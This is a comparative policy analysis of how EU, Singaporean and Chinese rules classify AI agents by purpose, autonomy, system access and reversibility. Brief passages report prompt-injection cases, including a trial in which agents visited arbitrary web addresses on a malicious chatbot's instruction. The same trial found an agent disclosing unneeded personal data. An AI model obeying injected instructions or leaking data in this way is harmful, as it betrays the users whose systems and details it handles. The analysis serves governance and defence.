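An agent's tools matter more under the rule on broad marketing, which treats an all-purpose agent as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. The Commission means this especially for agents whose functions make such uses possible and easy to predict. An assistant that can open attachments and compare documents can obviously rank CVs, unlike one that can only set reminders. Providers of agents with more functions therefore have to write their exclusions more carefully.

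Even so, the rule depends on the use the provider intends rather than on how dangerous the agent is. A provider can avoid the high-risk category by clearly excluding recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses in all its materials, without removing any of the agent's tools. Most providers of general-purpose agents will probably exclude these uses, because otherwise they would have to meet all the high-risk duties for uses that may bring in little revenue.

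### Can an agent use the exceptions?

A system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it meets one of four conditions. All four are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The examples below follow the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
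| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed eligibility decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal rules relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

Meeting one condition is enough, and the provider does not have to show separately that the system is safe. But the Commission wants all four conditions interpreted narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Systems that are high-risk under the product route cannot use these exceptions.

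Suppose a welfare office uses an agent for benefit claims. The agent files incoming documents in fixed folders, marks exact duplicates, returns incomplete forms to claimants and looks up the relevant rules. Each of these tasks closely resembles one that the draft would allow. The agent may do them all at night without approval, with write access to the office's case system, and it may send letters that nobody can take back. None of this counts against it under the four conditions.

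Now the office asks the agent to note in each file whether the claimant seems eligible. The agent is evaluating individual cases, so its work is no longer preparatory. It would lose the exception even if the office cut its access to read-only and a caseworker then checked every file from the beginning. The exceptions therefore depend on how much a system influences a decision about a person, and hardly at all on what it can do to other systems.

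The note on eligibility would probably also be profiling, which rules out all four exceptions. Profiling is any automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement about them. The Commission's draft applies the rule quite strictly. One of its examples is a tool that looks for deviations from a company's usual recruitment decisions. The tool might otherwise qualify for an exception, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, even though the law's main concern in recruitment is presumably the applicants.

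Autonomy may still make the exceptions harder to use. A provider relying on one has to describe a limited task and be confident that the system will keep to it. This is easy for an agent that follows a fixed procedure. But an agent told to "get this file ready for the caseworker" decides what "ready" means, and it might write a summary that begins with the claimant's old debts. That summary could influence the decision, though nobody asked for an evaluation. A provider who wants the exception should probably restrict the agent's instructions and tools so that it cannot write such a summary.

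One sentence in the draft could exclude agents from the exceptions almost entirely. The paragraph on linked systems removes the exception only where the parts together have a high-risk purpose. The sentence, in a later paragraph, removes it from any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without that limit. On a literal reading, the welfare office's filing agent would become high-risk if the office connected it to an agent that orders stationery. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the sentence refers back to a paragraph on a different subject, and a narrower reading that keeps the limit fits the draft's aim of preventing circumvention. But a provider would be taking a risk by relying on the narrower reading before the Commission clarifies the sentence.

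Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. Nobody has to approve the decision in advance, so mistakes may be discovered only after an agent has been in use for some time. Providers must write down their reasons before selling the system, including why it does not perform profiling, and register it in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form, but the Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement because they considered it crucial for market surveillance. Authorities can ask for the written assessment, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

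### Autonomy and reversibility in Article 7

The Commission can add, modify or remove uses on the Annex III list by delegated act, under powers given to it by the Parliament and the Council. Article 7 allows an addition only if the use is in one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from uses already listed.

The Commission must consider eleven criteria when judging that risk, all listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*. One is how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override a decision or recommendation that may lead to harm. Another is whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse, given the technical means available. The rest include how widely people use the system, how much harm it has already caused, whether those affected can opt out, how vulnerable they are, what benefits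 the system brings and whether existing EU law already provides redress.

Under the Act, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible", even if somebody can technically undo the action. If an office wrongly refuses somebody's benefits, the Commission cannot treat the harm as minor just because the office could pay the money later. The claimant may have lost their flat by then.

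Article 7 covers only harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the rule treats all of these as not easily reversible. The Commission can therefore hardly ever use reversibility to leave a use off the list or to distinguish one harmful use from another, except perhaps by separating harms that are difficult to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse.

System access is not among the eleven criteria. The closest criterion is the nature and amount of data that a system processes, especially sensitive personal data such as health records. This covers part of what an agent can read, but not whether it can change or delete anything or which tools it has.

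The Article 7 criteria also apply to a use as a whole. If the Commission listed a new use partly because systems in that field act very autonomously, the listing would still cover a system that asks for approval at every step. So a provider cannot use the criteria to show that its agent is less risky than others with the same purpose.

So far, autonomy and reversibility do not seem to have affected the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The European Commission's first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), proposed no additions. The Commission wrote that a change requires a demonstrable risk comparable to those already listed, "not merely technological novelty or public concern". When it decided against adding a use, it mostly cited a lack of evidence of harm or the existence of other rules. It declined to add cameras that detect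 traffic offences, for instance, mainly because the consequences of such offences are less intrusive than those of crimes.

The review's main evidence on actual harm was 3,791 incidents that the OECD had collected, largely from media reports, between January 2024 and May 2025. The Commission examined about 30% of them in detail and found that a third of those, roughly 380, were likely to fall under the eight areas of Annex III. Many reports were too short to classify precisely. The review does not mention agents, and its data end before many of today's agents came into use, so it is weak evidence about whether Annex III suits them. The next yearly review is due in 2026.

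### Autonomy and tools in the rules for models

Autonomy and tool use matter more in the rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission applies criteria in Annex XIII when it decides for itself that a model poses systemic risk, instead of relying on the computation used to train the model. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act, says that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be "decisive" under point (e) of that annex.

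If autonomy is a design choice, as Feng and colleagues argue, the annex is perhaps best read as being about how well a model could work alone. This is still useful to know, because a model that can complete long tasks with tools makes more powerful agents possible.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, which the Commission says includes considering the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. A retailer that gives an agent built on the model permission to delete its databases gets no new duties from the model's systemic-risk designation.

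Who built the agent can affect who supervises it, though. The 2026 amendment made the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. The AI Office will therefore usually supervise an agent sold by the developer of its model, while national authorities supervise an agent that a smaller company builds on another company's model.

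### What applies now

No provider of an agent has to meet the high-risk duties yet. These were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in products, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July.

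The delay is partly because the technical standards for how providers can comply were not ready. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August. They published the first of the standards, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

Other parts of the Act already apply to agents. Transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people or generate content since 2 August 2026. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities have applied since February 2025, and the Commission notes that providers may need to build safeguards into their agents to comply.

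The guidelines on classification still appear to be a draft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the public consultation, with formal adoption to follow. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but there was no public sign of it by early December. The positions on human approval, linked agents and broad marketing could therefore still change. The guidelines can interpret but not remove intended purpose, the four exceptions and the criteria in Article 7, because these are in the Act itself.

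### Does the list miss powerful agents?

The main objection to a list of uses is that an agent with no listed use can still do great damage. For example, an agent that controls a furniture maker's entire ordering and payment system could pay the wrong suppliers, cancel every order and delete the backups. It is not high-risk under the Act because it neither makes decisions about people in a listed area nor keeps anyone physically safe. Giving it more access would not change that. Agent B raises much the same problem.

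The Commission could not easily fix this by extending the list, because it can add uses only within the eight areas, and business software is not one of them. A new area would presumably require new legislation, and the Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028. Even then, the harm would not fit well, because a ruined order book is mostly an economic loss rather than harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

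This kind of gap already exists for systems that are not agents in the sense used here, such as chatbots that only talk. In *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, Smith (2026) criticises the treatment of self-help therapy chatbots, which he links to documented deaths in Europe. The Commission acknowledges in its review that most such chatbots fit none of the listed uses unless they also do something like recognise emotions. It decided to monitor them and see how other rules work first. The case shows that a product can raise serious safety concerns and remain outside the high-risk category because its purpose is not on the list.

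A proposal from the same review is more relevant to agents. Several respondents to a public consultation wanted the critical infrastructure category to include systems on which reliability and continuity depend, as well as safety components. This would probably make some agents that run servers or networks high-risk, although it would not change the furniture maker's case. The Commission has marked the proposal for monitoring too.

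The Commission argues in a help-desk answer that the AI Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. Other EU laws also deal with many of the harms. When one member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware, the Commission answered that existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity, seemed to cover the risk sufficiently. It also found that almost half of the 3,791 incidents were either outside the scope of the AI Act or sufficiently covered by other EU laws, such as those on data protection and copyright.

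This answers the claim that agents are unregulated, but not the claim that the Act puts some of them at the wrong risk level. The furniture maker's agent is covered as an AI system, but it falls into the minimal-risk category, or the transparency category if it talks to people. Other laws help with particular harms. Data protection law matters if the agent leaks customers' addresses, but much less if it deletes the company's own invoices. The figure of almost half is also hard to interpret, because it combines incidents that another law covers with incidents outside the Act, including military ones.

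How serious the gap is depends on who is harmed. The furniture maker already has good reason to keep its agent from deleting its backups, and may not need a law to make it do so. The harder cases are agents that can seriously harm outsiders without making any decision about them, such as by taking down a service that thousands of other businesses rely on. The Act's list does little to cover these agents unless the service counts as critical infrastructure and the agent counts as a safety component.

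The 2026 amendment contains a different kind of test that could in principle be used for agents. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and systems without adequate safeguards whose design or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A provider therefore cannot avoid it just by describing its product differently.

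A similar rule for agents could make a system high-risk if its tools made serious, irreversible damage foreseeable and nothing reliably prevented it. Such a rule would directly count access and reversibility. It would be harder to apply than the rule on images because customers usually decide what an agent can access, so the provider might be held responsible for permissions it never saw. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, and its AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

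## How does Singapore rate the risk of an agent?

Singapore's guidance uses autonomy, system access and reversibility as risk criteria, whereas the EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. The furniture maker's agent, which controls all of a company's orders and payments, would look risky on most of Singapore's criteria. However, the guidance is voluntary and does not combine the criteria into an official risk level. Each organisation decides for itself how risky its agent is and whether to accept the risk.

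Singapore's main document is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA wrote for organisations that deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first framework in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly.

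In the first version, IMDA listed five factors that affect the impact of a harm and three that affect its likelihood. Version 1.5, released on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, has five of each, and IMDA says the list is not exhaustive. IMDA updated the document again on 5 June.

### The impact factors

The first impact factor is the agent's domain and use, meaning how much error is acceptable in the job. IMDA contrasts an agent that carries out financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. An agent that handles refund requests for a travel agency is closer to the former. Version 1.5 also covers how many business processes the agent supports and how critical they are. If the refund agent issued tickets as well, its failure would stop more of the agency's work. This factor resembles the EU's classification by use, but has no official list of high-risk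 uses.

Access to sensitive data is the next factor. The refund agent might need passport numbers, which it could leak. Version 1.5 treats the risk as higher if an agent can store such data between sessions, because it could then disclose one customer's details while helping another.

The third factor is access to external systems. An agent that sends data to an airline's booking system could send too much of it, or disrupt the system by making too many requests.

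The scope of an agent's actions depends on whether it can only read data or also change it, and on how many different actions its tools allow. A refund agent with three narrow tools has a small scope, even if one of them cancels bookings. Its scope would be far larger if the agency let it operate a whole computer instead.

The last impact factor is reversibility. Version 1.5 added a note that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The note is an improvement because it makes assessors consider whether a change can be reversed legally as well as technically. For example, the travel agency can restore a cancelled booking in its own records within seconds, but the airline may already have sold the seat.

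The framework applies its reversibility factor only to agents that can modify data or systems. The factor therefore excludes leaks by a read-only agent, such as Agent A sending applicants' phone numbers to a stranger's server, even though they are permanent. An assessor would have to identify such a leak under sensitive data or external access, and neither factor covers whether anyone can undo the harm.

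### The likelihood factors

In the likelihood table, autonomy means whether the agent must follow a set procedure or can plan the whole workflow itself. The refund agent might follow the agency's refund policy line by line or have instructions to use its best judgement.

Task complexity depends on how many steps a task has and how much analysis each step needs. IMDA's example of a simple task is extracting action points from a meeting transcript, and its example of a complex one is applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders. An agent with little autonomy can still face a complex task, because the procedure it follows may require difficult judgements. For example, a refund policy may cover both a single cancelled flight and half of a trip with three airlines, but the second refund is harder to work out.

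External systems appear again here because they can contain untrusted text. An agent that uses only a knowledge base that colleagues maintain is less exposed to prompt injection than one that reads the open web. IMDA describes a trial that provides some direct evidence for this factor. Google and several Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer, and in some cases an agent visited arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to.

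The same trial found that an agent can disclose personal details unnecessarily even without an attacker. The testers had an agent fill in applications for social assistance and checked whether it left out irrelevant personal details. In a significant number of cases it included them, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required. IMDA gives no failure rates for either test, so the trial shows that these risks exist but not how much external access increases them.

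Version 1.5 added a factor for agents that an outside party provides or operates, since the organisation may have less control over such an agent and see less of what it does. The pharmaceutical company MSD addresses this risk by restricting vendors' agents to the vendors' own software by default. MSD reasons that a vendor will have tested its agent in its own product, but perhaps not with other companies' products.

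The other new factor is system complexity, which covers multiple agents, feedback loops and combinations of the other factors. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a limit. Even if each agent works perfectly by itself, the first could promise a customer a refund that the second blocks.

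The tables do not show how an attacker could exploit several factors together. For this, IMDA recommends threat modelling, which means working out the steps an attacker might take, and "taint tracing", which follows untrusted data through the system. It refers readers to guidance from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) for details. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) supplements the agency's 2024 general guidelines on securing AI systems. CSA released the final version on 17 June 2026, after a consultation in 2025, and its measures are also voluntary, according to *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

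### Why autonomy and reversibility are in different tables

Reversibility belongs under impact because it changes how much harm remains after the refund agent pays the wrong person, not the chance that it does so. Autonomy affects likelihood, since an agent that improvises is more likely to make a wrong payment than one that follows a procedure, though a wrong payment of $300 costs $300 either way. External access is in both tables because information moves both to and from external systems.

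The division also helps an organisation choose safeguards. A fixed procedure makes mistakes rarer, and a backup lets the organisation repair some of those that still happen.

Autonomy can also affect impact. Suppose the refund agent misreads an exchange rate. An employee who approves each refund may notice the error in the first one, but without that approval the agent could issue 400 wrong refunds overnight. The cost of each refund is the same, but the total harm is far greater. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA warns that agents act too fast for people to stop them in time and that an early mistake can grow over later steps, but the factor table lists autonomy only under likelihood. An assessor can work around this by defining the harm as a night of wrong refunds instead of a single wrong refund.

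The framework also leaves unclear whether human approval should lower an agent's autonomy rating. In the introduction, IMDA says that autonomy depends on both the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement, which it describes with user roles adapted from the Knight Institute. But the factor table mentions only the instructions. One assessor might therefore rate the refund agent low on autonomy because an employee approves its payments. Another might rate it high and count the approval later, as a safeguard. Either method could work, but counting the same approval twice would make the agent look safer than it is.

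### Action space and autonomy as a grid

IMDA illustrates the difference between action space and autonomy with four versions of a software engineering agent.

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them | Can browse the web and read and change files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
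| **More autonomy** | Can search and read any file to diagnose a problem, but cannot change files or use external systems | Can browse the web, write code, run tests and deploy fixes by itself |

The version at the top left is the safest, and the one at the bottom right, which closely resembles Agent B, is the riskiest. The grid does not rank the other two.

This problem gets worse as the number of factors grows. The two tables contain nine different factors if external access counts once. Suppose that each is simply high or low and that every combination is equally common. If one picks two agents at random, the chance that one of them is at least as high as the other on all nine factors is

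2 × (3/4)⁹ − (1/2)⁹ ≈ 15%.

For the other 85% of pairs, someone has to decide which factors matter more. The true share is probably lower, because the factors tend to rise together in real agents, but the tables alone often won't show which of two agents is riskier.

The grid is more useful for redesigning a single agent. Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from. The bank can't make the domain or the documents, which include tax submissions, less sensitive, but it has limited what the agents do. Each performs a narrow task, such as extracting or checking information, and only when a predefined workflow starts it. A person validates and approves the result.

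Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent that pays salaries. These payments are hard to reverse and leave little room for error. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in a secure part of the hardware that the agent cannot read. These controls don't make a payment to the wrong account easier to recover, but the agent cannot empty the company's account or leak the payroll. A risk rating based only on reversibility would not reflect the benefit of the cap.

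### Levels that companies set for themselves

Dayos has the clearest set of levels in IMDA's framework. It scores its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review.

| Tier | Share of requests | Severity and reversibility | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Resolve the request with the user, without an engineer |
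| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, but act only after an engineer approves |
| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Nothing |

For a Tier 1 request, such as a password reset, the agent proposes solutions until the problem is solved, and the user accepts or objects to each one. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a sample of these records biweekly. For a Tier 2 request, the agent can search logs and query connected systems to find the cause of a fault. Dayos says it may let the agent do some Tier 3 work once safeguards improve.

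This is the company's own account, with no outside evaluation, and Dayos sells the platform on which the agent runs.

Dayos argues that Tier 1 errors cause no lasting damage because every action in the tier is reversible. That depends on someone noticing the error in time. If the agent gives an employee access to the wrong folder, the mistake could go unnoticed for days until an audit, or much longer if the audit's sample doesn't include it. An engineer can then remove the access but not any copies the employee has made.

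Severity and irreversibility rise together across the three tiers, so the published table does not show how Dayos treats a request that is high on one and low on the other. For example, restarting the payroll server on payday might be severe but easy to reverse, while deleting an old meeting note might be trivial but permanent. The table also leaves out the third criterion, human review. If nobody can realistically review a task, that could be a reason either to automate it fully or to keep the agent away from it.

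The Chinese technology company Tencent sets levels for single actions instead of types of request. By default, its coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. Requests to the internet also need approval. CodeBuddy can ask again if an approved command later looks suspicious.

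Users and organisations can loosen these defaults for projects they consider less risky, such as an internal documentation site. Tencent's levels therefore depend partly on a judgement of the whole project's risk, which IMDA's factors are meant to inform.

### From capabilities to risks to controls

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, has a separate and more prescriptive framework, the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. It shares the abbreviation ARC with the rubric by Liu and colleagues but works differently. Its users start from what an agent can do, look up what could go wrong and then assign technical controls. According to GovTech Singapore's *What is Responsible AI?*, the agency developed the framework because agents are more prone to errors and misuse than simpler AI tools and because failures in government can have significant consequences.

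*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the method in full. A capability is an action that a system can carry out autonomously with its tools. The framework lists 13 capabilities, which are cognitive (such as planning), interactive (such as searching the internet or making business transactions) or operational (such as running code or managing files). If one agent in a system has a capability, the whole system has it.

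Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to tools because many search tools give an agent much the same capability, while a single connection to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, gives it many. A list of controls for every tool would also go out of date quickly. They are sceptical of a rival proposal to track agents along continuous scales of authority and autonomy, because they think organisations would struggle to measure either accurately or set thresholds.

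The framework therefore treats autonomy as part of the definition of a capability, rather than rating it on a separate scale. "Official communication", for example, means sending messages on an organisation's behalf without human oversight. An agent that drafts the same letters for an official to approve does not have this capability. This approach is easier to apply than a five-level scale, but it counts human approval in full even if the official approves the letters without reading them.

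After listing a system's capabilities, the developer consults a register of risks. Some are baseline risks, which apply to every agent because they come from its model, instructions, tools, memory or overall design. The others come with particular capabilities. Each entry combines a source of risk, a way the system could fail and the resulting harm. For example, an agent that can search the internet could encounter a malicious website that manipulates it through prompt injection. The register also includes suggested controls, such as filtering web content before it reaches the model.

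The developer scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keeps only those above the organisation's threshold. Basic controls are mandatory, developers can adapt the standard ones to some extent, and the framework recommends further controls for high-risk systems. Finally, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Khoo and colleagues apply this method to two invented systems. The first researches a topic on the web and writes a report. It has three capabilities and 38 possible risks, of which ten exceed the threshold and lead to 17 controls. The second builds simple web applications for people who can't program. It has seven capabilities and 48 possible risks, of which 25 exceed the threshold.

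Part of the difference between 10 and 25 relevant risks comes from the companies' thresholds, not from how risky the systems are. The imaginary company behind the research system ignores risks with a likelihood below 4, while the other company ignores those below 3. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge this. Readers therefore cannot use the number of relevant risks to compare agents from different organisations.

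Limiting an agent's system access can greatly lower some risk scores without changing others. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* assesses an existing fact-checking system that searches the web and an internal knowledge base. The system has read-only access, so the risk that it deletes or overwrites files gets the lowest score for both impact and likelihood. Prompt injection from malicious websites still scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood.

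GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* includes reversibility in its impact scale. The top score covers major irreversible harm to people, or a loss of more than $1 million. Scores of 4 and 3 cover reversible harm, with 3 for minor cases such as temporary stress. The scale has no obvious score for harm that is minor but irreversible, such as leaking somebody's private phone number.

The scale may also be hard to apply consistently. In the fact-checker example, returning unreliable information scores 5 for impact, the score for catastrophes, although the example describes fact-checking as relatively low-stakes. Organisations are supposed to adapt the scale to their own circumstances, which may explain the mismatch.

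GovTech Singapore gives three sample thresholds for organisations with different appetites for risk. A "conservative" organisation, such as a hospital, deals with any risk that scores at least 4 for impact, and any that scores at least 3 for both impact and likelihood. A "moderate" one, such as an online shop, deals only with risks that score at least 3 for both. An "aggressive" one, such as an early-stage start-up, deals with risks that score 5 for impact, and those that score at least 4 for impact and at least 3 for likelihood.

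In these samples, a catastrophic but unlikely risk, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, exceeds the threshold for the hospital and the start-up but not for the online shop. The supposedly moderate shop could therefore ignore a risk that the aggressive start-up has to manage. This is probably an oversight, and an organisation could fix it by adding a rule for catastrophic risks.

### What Singapore leaves open

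IMDA sets no weights or thresholds for its factors and no official risk levels, so it doesn't say whether poor reversibility matters more than high autonomy, or how many worrying factors make an agent unsuitable. GovTech's framework provides scales and sample thresholds but leaves the final choice to each organisation. MSD has five levels and Dayos has three, so "level 3" at one company doesn't necessarily correspond to "tier 3" at the other.

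There are good reasons not to set official risk levels or fixed weights. Khoo and colleagues note that the same failure can have very different consequences for a small manufacturer, a multinational bank and a government. Agents are also changing quickly, and IMDA added two factors within four months without having to withdraw any official levels. Nobody has good data for deriving fixed weights, so they would only look more precise. Khoo and colleagues leave it to future work to test their risks and controls against evidence.

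Singapore also does not fix when an organisation should reassess an agent. IMDA advises organisations to choose their own triggers, and suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, than for changes to the model or to the agent's autonomy. But editing a prompt can also change an agent's autonomy. If the travel agency replaces the refund procedure in its prompt with "use your best judgement", it makes the agent more autonomous by IMDA's definition.

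The most serious gap is that the framework sets no limit on the risk an organisation may impose on people outside it. IMDA asks each organisation to decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is tolerable. That works fairly well if the organisation is the one harmed by a mistake, as Dayos is when its agent mishandles an internal request. It works less well for the travel agency's customers, who could lose their money or have their passport details leaked but have no say in how much risk the agency accepts. Other laws may give them a remedy after the harm has occurred.

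## How does China sort agents and the decisions they may take?

China's main policy on AI agents classifies the decisions an agent faces by who may take them, and separately classifies agents by where people use them and how much effect they could have. Autonomy and permissions matter in the first classification, but neither lists reversibility as a criterion. The policy is not binding law, although some accounts describe it that way.

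The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planner) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the policy on 8 May 2026. Its full title is the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. It defines agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation given in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. These include some robots, since the Opinions encourage "embodied" agents for cleaning, warehousing and childcare. The definition requires autonomy but doesn't grade it, unlike the Knight Institute's five-level scale.

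The Opinions promote agents at least as much as they control them. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants adoption of agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027. The Opinions describe 19 areas in which to develop agents, including laboratory research, power grids, fraud detection and court paperwork.

### Who may take a decision

The first classification divides decisions into those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take alone. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between the three but do not define them or give examples.

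Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an essay on permission systems for agents, illustrates what drawing the boundaries would involve. Someone asks a phone assistant to book a flight to Shanghai next week for at most 5,000 yuan. The agent has to read the calendar, confirm the traveller's identity, compare prices, choose a flight, submit the order and pay, and it may later have to change the ticket or get a refund. The agent can presumably compare prices on its own, but paying seems to need authorisation. It is less clear whether the agent may choose a cheaper ticket that can't be cancelled.

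Singapore's IMDA treats high autonomy as a reason to consider an agent riskier. In the Chinese classification, an assessor instead looks at a decision and works out how much autonomy the agent should have over it. The classification does not specify what the assessor should consider. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official blames agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions for privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. But the Opinions do not provide a scale for rating autonomy or permissions.

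Whatever the category, an agent may not exceed the user's authorisation. How well this protects anyone depends on what an authorisation looks like. If the user of the travel agent can tap "always allow" once, every later payment effectively moves from the second category to the third. Huxiu's essay describes a stricter design, in which the authorisation is a structured record of who gave it, how much the agent may spend and when it expires. Separate software checks each tool call against the record, so the limit holds even if the model misunderstands the request. When one agent passes work to another, the second may have only permissions that the first already has:

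permissions of the second agent ⊆ permissions of the first.

This rule stops a hotel-booking helper from opening the user's email if the travel agent cannot open it either. It isn't enough for money, though. A travel agent with a budget of 5,000 yuan could give three helpers a limit of 5,000 each. Every helper would obey the rule, and together they could spend 15,000. For a budget B split among n helpers with limits b₁ to bₙ, the system also has to ensure that

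b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

The Opinions also give users the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. A user can exercise that final say only by stopping an action beforehand or undoing it afterwards. When an agent acts alone, the user usually learns of the action once it is over, and then has no say if nobody can undo it. By inference, the rule would keep most irreversible actions out of the third category, but the Opinions do not state this.

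The three categories mainly protect the user, who may not be the person at risk. If a debt collector authorises its agent to send threatening letters, the agent can send them without exceeding its authorisation. The recipients have to rely on other rules for protection, including any that follow from the second classification.

### Sensitive sectors and everyday uses

The second classification sorts agents by where they are used and their potential impact. For "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses are allowed. They can then apply measures such as filing (registering a product with the authorities), testing and recalls. For lower-risk fields, such as everyday entertainment and office work, the government plans to rely on companies' assessments of their own compliance, information reporting, platform rules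 and industry self-regulation.

Singapore lets each organisation decide how much risk is tolerable, whereas the Chinese state intends to make that decision in sensitive sectors. China's sorting by scenario resembles the EU's list of high-risk uses, but the Opinions don't list the sensitive sectors. The closest they come is a sentence supporting mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment for finance, energy, government services and the courts as well, which seems likely.

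The inclusion of media suggests that "potential impact" means more than damage to people or systems. An agent that writes news summaries can influence what the public believes, even though it can't delete a database or move money. The Opinions also call for agents to comply with "mainstream societal values". An assessor in Singapore or Brussels would probably give these concerns much less weight.

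Office work is an odd example of a lower-risk field because it could cover both an agent that formats meeting minutes and one that pays suppliers and deletes old backups. If regulators look mainly at the scenario, both get the lighter treatment, and so would the furniture maker's agent that falls outside the EU's high-risk list. If they look closely at potential impact, the agent that pays suppliers and deletes backups could move to a higher-risk category. The Opinions provide no scale for impact and no rule for cases where the two criteria give different results.

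Reversibility is not a named factor here either. The closest reference is in a passage on research, which calls for tools to discover, intervene in, block and recover from agents' non-compliant behaviour. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, prints the original beside its English version, and the Chinese word used there, 恢复, means "recover" or "restore". But the passage treats recovery as a capability for developers to build, and an agent does not get a higher risk level because its actions can't be undone. Recalling a faulty agent that has filed 10,000 wrong tax forms would stop it from filing more, but wouldn't correct the ones already filed.

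The Opinions do not require officials to count permanent harm as part of potential impact, but an official could do so, much as IMDA includes reversibility among its impact factors.

### Is the policy binding?

Nair, in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, describes the Opinions as one of two binding regulations that China activated on 15 July 2026. This appears to be a mistake. The Opinions have no effective date and no penalties, and many of their provisions tell officials to explore, study, support or encourage something. Filing, testing and recalls are to follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so the Opinions themselves don't create the power to impose them. The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them "guidelines" and gives no effective date.

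A different set of rules, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, did take effect on 15 July and imposes requirements on providers of humanlike AI services, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The tracker lists the Opinions under 8 May as "issued".

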